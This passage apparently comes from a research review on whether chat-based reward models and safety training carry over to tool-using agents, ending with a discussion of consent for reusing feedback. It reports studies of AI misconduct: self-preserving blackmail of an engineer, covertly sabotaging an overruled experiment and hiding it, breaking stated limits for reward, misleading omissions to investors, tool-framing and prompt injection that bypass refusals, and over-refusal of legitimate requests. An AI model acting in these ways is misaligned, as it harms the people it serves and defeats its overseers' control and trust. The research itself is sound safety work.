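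Some of the scalar models in Plan-RewardBench were also tested on a chat benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), so their scores can be compared across the two uses. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models score four replies to each prompt, one of which is correct, so guessing gives 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked first in the paper's table and scored 96.7% on the safety questions, but it scored only 53.92% on Plan-RewardBench's harmful requests. Three other models' scores fell similarly.

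| Reward model | Safety in chat (chance 25%) | Harmful requests to agents (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 53.92% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 96.4% | 58.53% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 95.8% | 54.90% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 56.86% |

The drop is larger than it looks because guessing produces a higher score on the second test. Measured as a share of the distance from chance to a perfect score, the first model's result fell from about 96% to about 8%.

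The agent score is based on only 51 pairs, so its margin of error is about 14 points, and the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 68%. Even 68% would be far below its chat result. The other three models' results aren't independent confirmation, because all four models were tested on the same pairs.

A more serious difficulty is that the two tests require different judgments. In the chat test, the correct reply declines the request and the three wrong ones comply. When the request is for instructions for building a homemade tattoo gun, for example, a reward model can pick the correct reply by favouring whichever one refuses. A general preference for refusals is not much help in the agent test, because the worse run may also refuse, but too late or for a poor reason, or it may refuse something harmless.

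The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adding tools. Some of the drop would probably appear in a chat test with equally subtle pairs. A good evaluator can still find the right answers, since GPT-5 found most of them and the two human annotators agreed more closely on this group than on any other. The comparison does show that a chat safety score of 96.7% was compatible with near-chance performance on agent refusals, so a developer who used the chat score to predict agent refusals would have been badly misled.

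### Reusing a reward model with a different policy

A reward model can also fail with a new policy, even when the tasks stay the same. In the first of two tests of this, Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to select answers. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest. Reward models with higher scores on RewardBench 2 tended to pick better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

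They then used 17 of the reward models in separate training runs. Each run started from the same policy, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Some of the reward models came from the same family as the policy. Some came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 but was trained differently afterward. Others came from the policy's family but were trained on a different set of prompts.

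| Reward model | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family and prompts, decent score | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same family and prompts, poor score | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same family, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different family | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points. One that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1 points because it came from the same model family as the policy. Yet the three reward models from the other family were the best of all 17 at selecting answers, so a reward model that is poor for training can still be good for filtering outputs.

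Malik and colleagues identify the mismatch as the cause but do not establish how it produces the effect. One plausible reason is that selection leaves the policy unchanged, so a mistaken score affects only one answer, whereas training can shift the policy toward kinds of output that the reward model scores inaccurately. The experiment used a single small policy and only five mismatched reward models, so the size of the effect may well differ for larger systems.

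They advise developers to reuse the recipe for a good reward model (the data, settings and training procedure) rather than the checkpoint, which is the saved, trained model. Developers would start from a model in the policy's own family and train a new reward model on suitable prompts. On this evidence, preference data remain more useful after a change of policy than the reward model trained on them.

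If the company's mail agent comes from a different model family than its chat assistant, training a new reward model on the old comparisons removes the mismatch. But those comparisons contain no deletions, so they still don't determine the reward for deleting mail.

### How much survives a change of data

Reward models lose some accuracy even when they are applied to a different chat dataset. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The datasets differ in their prompts, reply style and who or what supplied the judgements. Reward models trained on another dataset's original labels were on average 5.22 points less accurate than models trained on the dataset used for the test.

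The average loss in accuracy, calculated from the published figures, is about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. In the worst case, a Qwen model trained on one helpfulness dataset trailed by nearly 14 points on another. But in four of the 24 transfers, the model trained on a different dataset did better than the one trained on the dataset being tested. All four were tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, in which people compare safer replies with less safe ones. Judgements about harm may transfer better between chat datasets than judgements about helpfulness, though six datasets are too few to be confident of this, and none of the data involved agents.

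Le and colleagues focus mainly on strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels. They propose a penalty that keeps such a model's internal representations close to those it had before reward training. On unfamiliar datasets, the penalty cut the average shortfall from 6.37 points to 5.45. This modestly supports the idea that pretrained knowledge can fill gaps in preference data, and that training on one source with too little constraint can damage that knowledge.

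Developers can make a reward model more accurate on a new use if they have examples of that use, even without any judgements about them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes a method called DIAL, which adds a second output to the reward model. This output, a critic, is trained to distinguish old data from new using the model's internal representations. Training also adjusts those representations to make the two hard to distinguish, while the reward output learns only from judgements on the old data.

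DIAL's most successful transfer was from English to other languages. The researchers trained on English judgements of questions and answers from Reddit, then tested on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. An ordinary reward model trained on the English data averaged 62.1% in the other languages. DIAL averaged 66.1%, within a fraction of a point of a model trained directly on judgements in the target language. These conditions are about as favourable as a transfer can have, because the test items were translations of the same sort of material and the standard for a good answer stayed the same.

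DIAL helped much less when the task changed from rating short texts to rating long ones. Wu and Choudhury trained reward models to rate short fragments of argument and tested them on long student essays. The correlation with the true ratings was 0.52 for the ordinary model, 0.58 with DIAL, and 0.86 for a model trained on essays. Moving from judging chat replies to judging long agent runs seems more like this case than like translation.

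Wu and Choudhury also prove that if the learned reward changes only gradually between similar inputs, its error on the new data can exceed its error on the old data by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two datasets. A mail agent needs a reward that changes sharply between a written plan to delete mail and the command that carries it out, which loosens this bound. DIAL could also erase the difference between proposing a deletion and performing one, because it makes chat and agent runs look alike inside the model. DIAL has not been tested on agents, so it is unclear how serious this risk is.

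A reward model trained for chat can apparently recognise when an agent has met an error and dealt with it. On the 361 error-recovery pairs in Plan-RewardBench, which test transfer to agents directly, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 75.35%, slightly ahead of the best judge at 74.93%. Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar models can use explicit signals such as error messages, which take less reasoning to detect than a flaw in a plan.

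However, the Llama version of the same reward model scored only 65.10%, so the ability depends on the particular model. Evaluators also tended to give credit for any retry, even one that repeated the failed call exactly. And an error message describes the problem in text, but not every mistake produces one. The mail system may report success when an agent deletes the wrong folder.

### Rewards made for the agent's task

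Developers who train agents can avoid the question by building a new reward. In *EnvFactory* (2026), a system for training tool-using agents in simulated environments, the reward combines three quantities:

R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length

R_traj measures how well the agent's calls match a reference sequence, R_state checks whether the databases end in the correct state, and P_length penalises needlessly long sequences of calls. The weights α and γ set the balance. For a mail agent, R_state would compare the final mailbox with the correct one, so an agent that deleted the wrong mail would gain nothing by writing a reassuring message. The length penalty also discourages the padding that evaluators in Plan-RewardBench tended to reward.

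*ParaAgent* (2026) still uses a judge but limits its role. One part of the reward measures how many of the expected tools the agent used. For the other part, the judge checks whether the answer is complete and correct, whether its claims match the tool results, and whether those results were sufficient for the task. An agent that answers a request for information without any evidence from tools receives −0.5, the same as for giving no answer. Where a program can check the result, the program's score replaces the judge's.

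These rewards depend on somebody knowing the right outcome in advance. This is possible with a simulated database, but a request to tidy an inbox may have many acceptable results, and only the owner can say which mail matters. Even in simulation, *EnvFactory* combines several measures because there is often more than one valid way to carry out a request. A check of the final state can also miss what the agent did along the way, such as reading private messages without changing anything.

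## Does safety training on conversations hold when the model acts?

A company can also skip the new reward and give tools directly to the policy it trained on chat. Safety training taught that policy to refuse some requests in conversation, such as writing an email that defrauds someone. Researchers test whether a model still refuses when it can also send the email by comparing its behavior on the same harmful request in chat and with tools.

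### Refusing in chat and refusing with tools

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) is an early comparison of this kind. It matched 100 harmful tasks for agents that operate a web browser with chat requests that had the same aim. For example, one chat request was for an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number, and in the browser version the agent had to write to a particular person. GPT-4o attempted 12% of the chat requests and 74% of the browser tasks. The increase was smaller for other models, including Claude 3 Opus, which went from 2% to 11%. The researchers counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, so the figures reflect willingness more than skill. The models date from 2024, though, and developers have since changed their safety training.

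Later models show the gap too. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, used 1,040 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair had the same intent, but one was stated directly and the other was expressed as operations on tools. GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, refused 85.2% of the direct requests and 45.0% of the tool requests. The refusal rate fell from 76.9% to 46.3% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

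The models still mostly refused hate speech, but they complied with more than half of the tool requests in areas such as fraud and discrimination. A plausible reason is that hate speech is harmful as text, so it looks much the same in a tool call as in a reply, whereas fraud can consist of steps that each look like office work. Deleting mail can also look routine when it is harmful, because the command is the same whether the message is an advertisement or evidence in a lawsuit.

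Average refusal rates don't show whether a model will act on a particular request that it refused in chat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same requests in chat and with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it had refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call when it had tools. Command R 7B had the lowest figure, mainly because it used tools less. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, and every call it made on a harmful request broke a rule.

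Gupta and colleagues also added safety reminders to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. For Gemma 3 27B, the share of chat refusals that turned into forbidden calls dropped from 25% to 3%. For Qwen3-14B, it dropped only from 63% to 39%.

Several things change at once when a chat model becomes an agent. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of these changes by giving eight open models the same harmful requests in a series of steps from chat to action. Adding a system prompt that encouraged tool use, without any tools, made little difference. Showing the models the tools but telling them to answer in words lowered refusal rates in all eight, by between 6 and 39 percentage points. Telling the models to act lowered the rates by 15.5 to 84.4 points compared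 with chat. The largest drop was in Llama 3.1 8B, which went from refusing 94.1% of requests to refusing 9.6%.

The same team could still tell from the models' internal activity whether a request was harmful. With tools present, however, the models refused only when that signal was considerably stronger. So what a model has learned about harm may carry over to tool use better than its habit of refusing does. The sizes of the drops are less certain, because the researchers used another model to judge chat replies but judged tool use by searching for particular calls.

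The effect can also be small. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images and found that tool use raised the rate of failed refusals by only about 4 points, under both short and detailed instructions. The effect may be smaller partly because the tools included one for zooming in on an image, which can't do much damage by itself.

A model can refuse in words and still make the forbidden tool call in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) saw this in all six leading models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It happened 219 times even under system prompts that told the models to check whether an action was authorised. Some of these cases may be milder than they sound. The researchers scored refusals on the final message, written after all tool calls had ended, and in most domains they counted any call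 to a data tool as forbidden. A model that opened patient records and then declined to hand them over would therefore have been included. It would still have read private records without authorisation, and a reviewer who saw only its last message would have recorded a proper refusal.

### Harm that the user never asked for

Refusal training deals mainly with harmful requests from users. A mail agent also reads text from strangers, some of whom may write instructions hoping the agent will follow them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 120 scenarios for *ClawSafety* in which the user asks for ordinary office work and a file, email or web page contains harmful instructions. Five models, running in the OpenClaw agent software, completed the harmful action in between 40% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 75% (GPT-5.1) of cases.

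The scenarios have no chat version, so these rates don't measure how much safety the models lost in moving from chat. The researchers had also refined the planted text until it worked on leading models, so the rates are higher than an ordinary user should expect. Two results are still relevant to the inbox case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never took a destructive action in the OpenClaw trials, while GPT-5.1 did so in about 60% of the cases that called for one. When Wei and colleagues moved Sonnet 4.6 to another agent framework, its overall rate rose from 40.0% to 48.6%, and its rate for instructions planted in emails rose from 45.0% to 62.5%.

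### Why Claude 4 misbehaved in agentic tests

The comparisons so far show that refusals often fail to carry over, but outsiders can't see which training data were responsible. Anthropic, which has access to its own training data, investigated a failure in its models. In 2025 it had published tests of what it calls agentic misalignment, which put a model working as an agent in a fictional dilemma. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads company emails showing that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

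Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such conduct. Training on other work, such as coding, might have had a bad side effect. Or the safety training might have had a gap, leaving the model to fall back on what it had absorbed from web text, including much science fiction about dangerous AI. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of the data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tools. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat.

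In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the story was called Claude, and more often when it was not. This suggests that the safety training was tied to the Claude character and had less effect when the model played a different one. The team then trained a model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. Misbehaviour fell significantly, even though none of the stories was designed around blackmail or the other tests. This is what one would expect if the model had been relying on ideas about AI from earlier training text.

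To check the other two explanations, the team trained several versions of a smaller model with reinforcement learning. Improvements from the stories and other documents lasted through this training, and even the version without them behaved better as it continued. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the training was not causing the problem. The evidence is weaker for coding and similar work, because the team used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, which they expected to help. A remedy can also work without removing the original cause. The gap in training fits the evidence well as an explanation, but nobody has rerun Claude 4's training with the gap filled and everything else unchanged.

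### Correct actions were not enough

The team tried the obvious fix, which was to train on examples that resembled the test. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, then kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent declined the unethical option. After training on them, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 15% of test runs, down from 22%. This is a small gain, given that the data closely matched the new use and contained only the right action.

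Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, the reward model it used in RLHF, but the results were worse than with the first filter. They believe that this model, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations. If they are right, the weakness that benchmarks find in chat reward models on agent runs mattered in practice here, because a developer who used the old feedback to pick new training examples would have picked worse ones.

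Adding reasons worked much better. The team gave the model extra instructions for writing its responses, such as to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, then removed those instructions before training. The agent in these transcripts still declined the unethical option, but more of its answer explained why. In one, it described altering performance data as falsifying records and looked for a proper channel to object. Training on such transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

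| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agent declines the unethical option | 30 million | 15% |
| Agent declines and explains its values | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

### Chat advice that changed how the model acted

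The last line of the table complicates the diagnosis. The model had misbehaved as an agent after safety training that was nearly all chat, but further training on a different kind of chat fixed the problem as effectively as training on 28 times as much agent-like data. In these conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant, which has no tools and nothing to gain, gives advice.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human sign-off, because attacks now move faster than his staff can approve responses. The assistant declines to name a threshold and says the decision belongs to several people, including operations staff and perhaps regulators. It asks why an earlier automated response caused a blackout and suggests approving easily reversed steps fastest. Much of this would be good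 advice for a mail agent too, although no agent appears in the conversation.

The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, ahead of the models trained on near-copies of the test. This favours the advice data, since a model can learn to pass one test without improving elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues describe something like this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the near-copies. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

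The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each response in the training data, then rewrote it with the relevant part of its constitution in view, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should think and behave. When the team left out the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test runs. Training on chat conversations about the same dilemmas but with weaker answers was therefore little better than no extra training.

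This result gives companies only limited support for reusing old feedback. It shows that feedback on conversations can improve what a model does with tools, so chat data shouldn't be dismissed because of its format. But Anthropic wrote the advice data to fix this problem, and Claude supplied the answers. Ordinary chat feedback was already in Claude 4's training and had not prevented the blackmail. In the inbox case, training on a comparison of two tidy-looking replies would probably help less than training on a careful answer to someone asking whether to delete a colleague's messages from a shared account.

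More varied training also helped. In another experiment, the team added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to harmlessness tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. The user's request stayed the same, the tools were never useful, and a human was always present. When training included some of these altered tasks, the model improved faster on the agentic tests, by a small but noticeable amount. Because the team added the tools and the new system prompts together, the experiment doesn't show how much the tools contributed. The result still fits Rodríguez and colleagues' finding that visible tools lower refusals even before a model has used any. A model that has learned to refuse with tools in view faces a smaller change when it moves from chat to agentic tasks.

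Format clearly matters, but agent-like examples without reasons helped less than chat examples with reasons. The content and variety of the feedback seem to matter at least as much as its resemblance to the new use. Kutasov and colleagues found further support for this by training on documents, which resemble neither chat nor agent work. In one series of experiments, a large set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

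They acknowledge that a model that passes their main tests, which cover blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, may still misbehave in situations nobody has tried. Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized Claude models, and other companies may not get the same results with their own models. They think the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. They also do not fully understand why the methods work. They hypothesize that the advice teaches ethical reasoning, but it may also have worked by making the model more cautious in general.

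### When later training weakens earlier safety

Developers who give a chat model tools usually also train it to use them well, and this can undo some of its earlier safety training. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained several chat models on harmless examples of web browsing or coding. Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on ordinary web tasks rose from 2.4% to 22.4%. It also completed 61.9% of harmful web tasks, up from 23.8%, and refused 7.9%, down from 31.8%. After training on code, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 3.2% of harmful coding tasks, down from 19.9%.

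Some of the extra harm came from extra skill. A model that can hardly operate a website can't do much damage on one, whatever it is willing to try. After web training, Qwen2.5 7B completed 57.1% of the harmful tasks, up from 14.3%, although it refused slightly more of them than before. For a company deciding whether to release an agent, the harm is real whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. A model that has stopped refusing needs its refusals restored. If the model never refused much and has only now become competent, its earlier low rate of harm was weak evidence about its values.

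Reinforcement learning can leave a model's ordinary refusals intact but weaken its safety in a way that a chat test would miss. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions by searching, and rewarded correct answers. The trained Qwen model refused harmful requests about as strongly as it had before training, scoring 92.5% compared with 91.8%. But when a run began with a search, before the model had responded to the request, the trained models searched for harmful material far more readily than the originals. The safety of their searches fell by as much as 69%.

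The likely cause is that the reward favours searches that closely follow the question, which is good practice when the question is harmless. The models' earlier training had taught them to turn a harmful request into a safer search, such as one about the legal consequences of a crime. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for searches whose internal representation moved in a harmful direction, which restored the original level of safety without making answers less accurate. A company that reran its old refusal tests after training with the original reward would see almost no change, and might conclude that its earlier safety work had survived.

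### Safety training that lasted

Safety training is less fragile in some other experiments. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used 144 simulated tasks in which most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user whose disk is almost full asks the agent to delete some files. A good agent finds out what is safe to delete, or asks the user, rather than refusing.

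All 19 open models that Plaut initially tested scored poorly on safety because they tended to act at the first opportunity. When one was asked to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but not told by how much, it picked a number. The models' developers had already given them safety training, so this is another sign that training against harmful requests doesn't teach an agent when to check before acting.

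Plaut then trained four of the models on pairs of agent runs, first preferring the safer run and afterwards the more helpful one. After the first stage, the model that had guessed the dose asked for it instead. The second stage could have erased that improvement. To measure how much safety was left, he compared three versions of each model:

Persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

Here S_both is the safety score after both stages, S_help the score after helpfulness training alone, and S_safe the score after safety training alone. For example, if the scores were 2.34, 1.5 and 2.5, persistence would be 0.84 / 1.0, or 84%, which is also the average Plaut found.

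The order of training made a large difference. When helpfulness training came first and safety training second, almost none of the helpfulness gain remained. Safety and helpfulness traded off throughout, even though the data included runs that were both safe and helpful, so part of what lasted from safety training may have been a general reluctance to act. Plaut also can't rule out that his helpfulness training was too weak to undo the safety training. He used four small models, one training method and one set of tasks, and the second stage was much milder than the training that turns a chat model into a commercial agent.

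Plaut's results are compatible with those of Hahm and colleagues, who mostly measured whether models refuse harmful tasks after learning to complete harmless ones. Plaut did the safety training on the same kind of tasks he later used for helpfulness training. It seems reasonable to expect feedback on an agent's conduct to survive more agent training better than feedback on its conversations, but no study has yet trained the same model both ways and compared the results.

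A safety habit that lasts can also become a nuisance. An agent that has learned never to delete anything can't help an owner who wants old mail deleted. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, November 2026) tested whether an agent can learn both to respect a limit and to use a wider permission. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, completed office-style jobs with an allowance for outside services. Going over the allowance got more work done and earned more reward, but the instructions forbade it.

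One version of the agent learned from the task reward alone. Another learned from the task reward minus a penalty of 1 if it broke a stated limit at any point in the run. This penalty makes staying within the limits the better strategy only if it is larger than the extra reward from breaking them. For instance, if the best run within the limits earns 0.7 and the best run outside them earns 1.0, the penalty has to be above 0.3.

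| | Before training | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permission: broke a limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Narrow permission: finished within the limits | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Wide permission: made lawful use of the extra allowance | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Wide permission: work done (1 = all of it) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training on the task alone made the agent more productive and much less obedient, even though its instructions stated the limits. In a separate run where only a quarter of the tasks rewarded cheating, the agent eventually cheated in 97.9% of attempts on one type of job. The penalised agent respected the narrow limit and did considerably more when the permission widened. In one pair of runs, it went from 9 outside requests to 17 without breaking a rule. Its training also carried over to other jobs. On 32 new tasks where the rules for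 evidence and approval changed partway through, it finished properly in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on the task alone.

In these experiments, unlike in the inbox case, the instructions stated every limit and a program could check each one. Shen's agent also did not need to ask whether whoever widened the permission was entitled to do so, but a real mail agent may have to. Still, the study suggests that feedback that trains an agent to follow the permission it has been given is likely to remain useful when that permission changes, whereas feedback that trains a fixed set of refusals may not.

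### Models in 2026

Anthropic reports that every Claude model from Opus 4.5 onwards received the newer kind of training, and that Opus 4.5 no longer misbehaves in the original tests. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures and found some in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They searched simulated workplaces for situations in which leading models act badly, then ran each situation 20 times per model.

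In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment and the project's leader has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, but many did so openly, by pausing work or changing files without authority and telling the team. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 8 runs, despite its perfect record on the original tests, and Opus 4.7 did it in 2. The researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the counts don't show which models are safest in general. Gemini also wrote in 12 runs that it might be in a test.

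Harm can also build up without a request that a chat model would recognise as harmful. In one case, GPT-5.5 is working on the laptop of a failing company's founder, who asks it to send investors a notice about their final payment. The files show that he has paid himself $35,000 and that a lawyer has told him not to send the notice yet. The agent sends it, writes a friendly reply that leaves out the payment to the founder, and removes that payment from a spreadsheet at his request. It refuses only when he asks it to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run, the model spots the problem at once and refuses to send the notice. In a third, it warns the investors without telling the founder. Feedback on refusing openly harmful requests gives little guidance here, because the agent has to notice what the files imply and then decide how far its authority goes.

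Anthropic's system cards describe newer models as mostly handling harmful agentic requests as well as or better than older ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, matched or beat Opus 4.8 across the company's agentic safety tests. Sonnet 5, released a month earlier, refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6. But according to Anthropic, it also refused more legitimate requests, so a higher refusal rate alone doesn't show better judgement.

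Current models can also become less safe in chat without becoming less safe as agents. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful chat requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. As an agent, it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as those models. A developer who looked only at the chat result would have expected the agent to get worse too.

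## What does a person agree to when giving feedback?

Old feedback can improve an agent's behavior even if nobody agreed to that use. Whether a company may train a mail agent on a comparison made for a chat assistant depends partly on what the annotator or user permitted. Philosophers have developed theories of permission, mostly by thinking about borrowed property, sex and medicine.

Consent makes an act permissible that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A neighbour who takes your car wrongs you unless you have told him he may take it, and so waived your claim against his doing so. Neil Manson points out in his essay *The Scope of Consent* that you keep your rights over the car and only make an exception to them, for some people and some acts. The acts you permit are the scope of your consent. In an example from Danielle Bromwich's 2023 review of a book also called *The Scope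 of Consent*, someone who lends you a new car permits you to run errands in it, but not to enter a demolition derby.

### What fixes the scope

The book is by the philosopher Tom Dougherty. Dougherty (2021) compares three accounts of what settles which acts a person has permitted.

On the intention account, you permit what you intend to permit. This gives people a lot of control over their own boundaries, but others can't see their intentions. Elise Woodard, in her *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, imagines a host who lends out a summer home and tells the guest to bring their dog. The host pictures a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador. Most people would think the guest may bring it, even if the host privately meant to exclude Labradors. Defenders of the intention account can reply that the host never consented to the Labrador, but the guest isn't to blame. Alexander,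 Hurd and Westen, in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is a state of mind, which can change what others may do before anyone hears of it.

On the communication account, you permit what you communicate to the other person. Your private reservations don't count, but the other person has to receive the message. Suppose a friend leaves you a note saying you may borrow her car, and the note falls behind a shelf before you read it. On this account she hasn't consented yet, which Dougherty finds hard to believe. Bromwich finds it more reasonable, because until you read the note you have no good reason to think you may take the car. Manson describes a related view that treats consent like a promise. If you promise to help clean a car and silently add "but only during a total eclipse", you have still promised to help.

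Dougherty defends an evidence account. On this view, consent is behaviour that deliberately expresses your will about what someone else does. It covers an act if there is enough evidence that you meant it to. The evidence includes conventions, the conversation, what the other person knows about you, and what they would learn by making the inquiries they owe you. A guest who is unsure about the dog may therefore have to ask. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

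Jonathan Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that Dougherty's account confuses having consent with having checked for it. In his example, you ask to use a neighbour's yard to meet some friends. She nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out her words. Ichikawa thinks she has consented, but you should still check. If you don't, you are careless with her rights but don't violate them. On Dougherty's account, her consent doesn't cover the gathering until you have better evidence of it, which you could get without her doing anything more. Woodard and Bromwich add that the account relies heavily on what both people must reasonably accept as evidence, which is often what they disagree about.

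If a company is unsure whether its users permitted a new use, Ichikawa and Dougherty both advise it to find out first. They disagree about how the company wrongs its users if it doesn't.

### Agreeing to an act and to what follows from it

Onora O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, argues that people consent to a proposal as it was described to them. Their consent doesn't automatically extend to what the description implies, or to the act's consequences or finer details. A patient may agree to a genetic test, for example, without agreeing to receive bad news. By the same reasoning, a user who agrees to help improve a chat assistant hasn't agreed to an agent that deletes mail, even if improving the assistant leads to that agent.

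Manson accepts that people can't agree to what they don't know about, but he thinks they can permit it. Suppose a patient lets a clinician take blood with a syringe that, unknown to her, came from Scotland. She never agreed to a Scottish syringe, but the clinician hasn't wronged her. If ignorance of any detail cancelled permission, nobody could ever permit anything. She does need to know that the clinician will pierce her skin, because doing that without her consent would violate her rights. The syringe's origin is normally irrelevant because using Scottish goods violates nobody's rights, but she can make it relevant by saying beforehand that she won't accept a Scottish syringe.

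Manson's test helps show which new uses of feedback need new permission. If a company trains the next version of its chat assistant on an annotator's old choices, the version number doesn't matter to her consent, just as the origin of a syringe doesn't matter to a patient's. Training an agent on those choices may not need new permission either, if she sold them for general use and they reveal nothing about her. But a user's conversation might mention a colleague's illness, and a model trained on it could repeat this to strangers. The user has a separate claim against that, which a general agreement to "improve the product" doesn't clearly waive. So the company needs new permission when a new use affects a claim that the old permission left in place, not merely because the use is new.

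In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp say that to authorise something, a person must substantially understand it, be substantially free of other people's control, and intentionally give permission. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders has not authorised the treatment.

Faden and Beauchamp distinguish knowingly authorising something from giving effective consent, which satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, Carol, who is 19, understands the risks and decides to give a kidney to her twin sister in a state where the age of consent for surgery is 21. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. Somebody who ticks a box without reading the text beside it can give effective consent without knowingly authorising anything.

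Some evidence suggests that this is common online. Lin Kyi (2024), in *It doesn't tell me anything about how my data is used*, summarises interviews with 23 European internet users about the notices websites show before collecting data. None felt well informed about data practices, and almost all said they didn't know what sites collected or why. The sample is small and the notices weren't about AI training, but users of chat assistants see very similar notices.

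### An annotator, a rater and a user who did nothing

The three accounts often agree about feedback, but not always. The table shows whether, under each account, the person has permitted the company to train an agent on the feedback.

| | Intention | Communication | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator whose contract allows use in any product | Yes, unless she privately meant chat only | Yes, if she understood the contract | Probably, unless everything else about the job pointed to chat only |
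| User who pressed a rating button | Only if she meant to help with products in general | Only if she understood a notice that covered agents | Depends on the notice, the product and the date |
| User who left training switched on | Yes, if she knew and was willing | No | No, unless she deliberately confirmed the setting |

The paid annotator has the clearest agreement. Suppose she signs a contract that lets the client use her choices in any product, but she dislikes agents and intends, without saying so, to help only with chat. Training an agent is outside her consent on the intention account, but within it on the communication account because she never stated the limit. The evidence account also mostly favours the client, since people generally expect paid work to belong to whoever paid for it. It would favour the client less if the recruiter, the instructions and every example had described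 a chat assistant.

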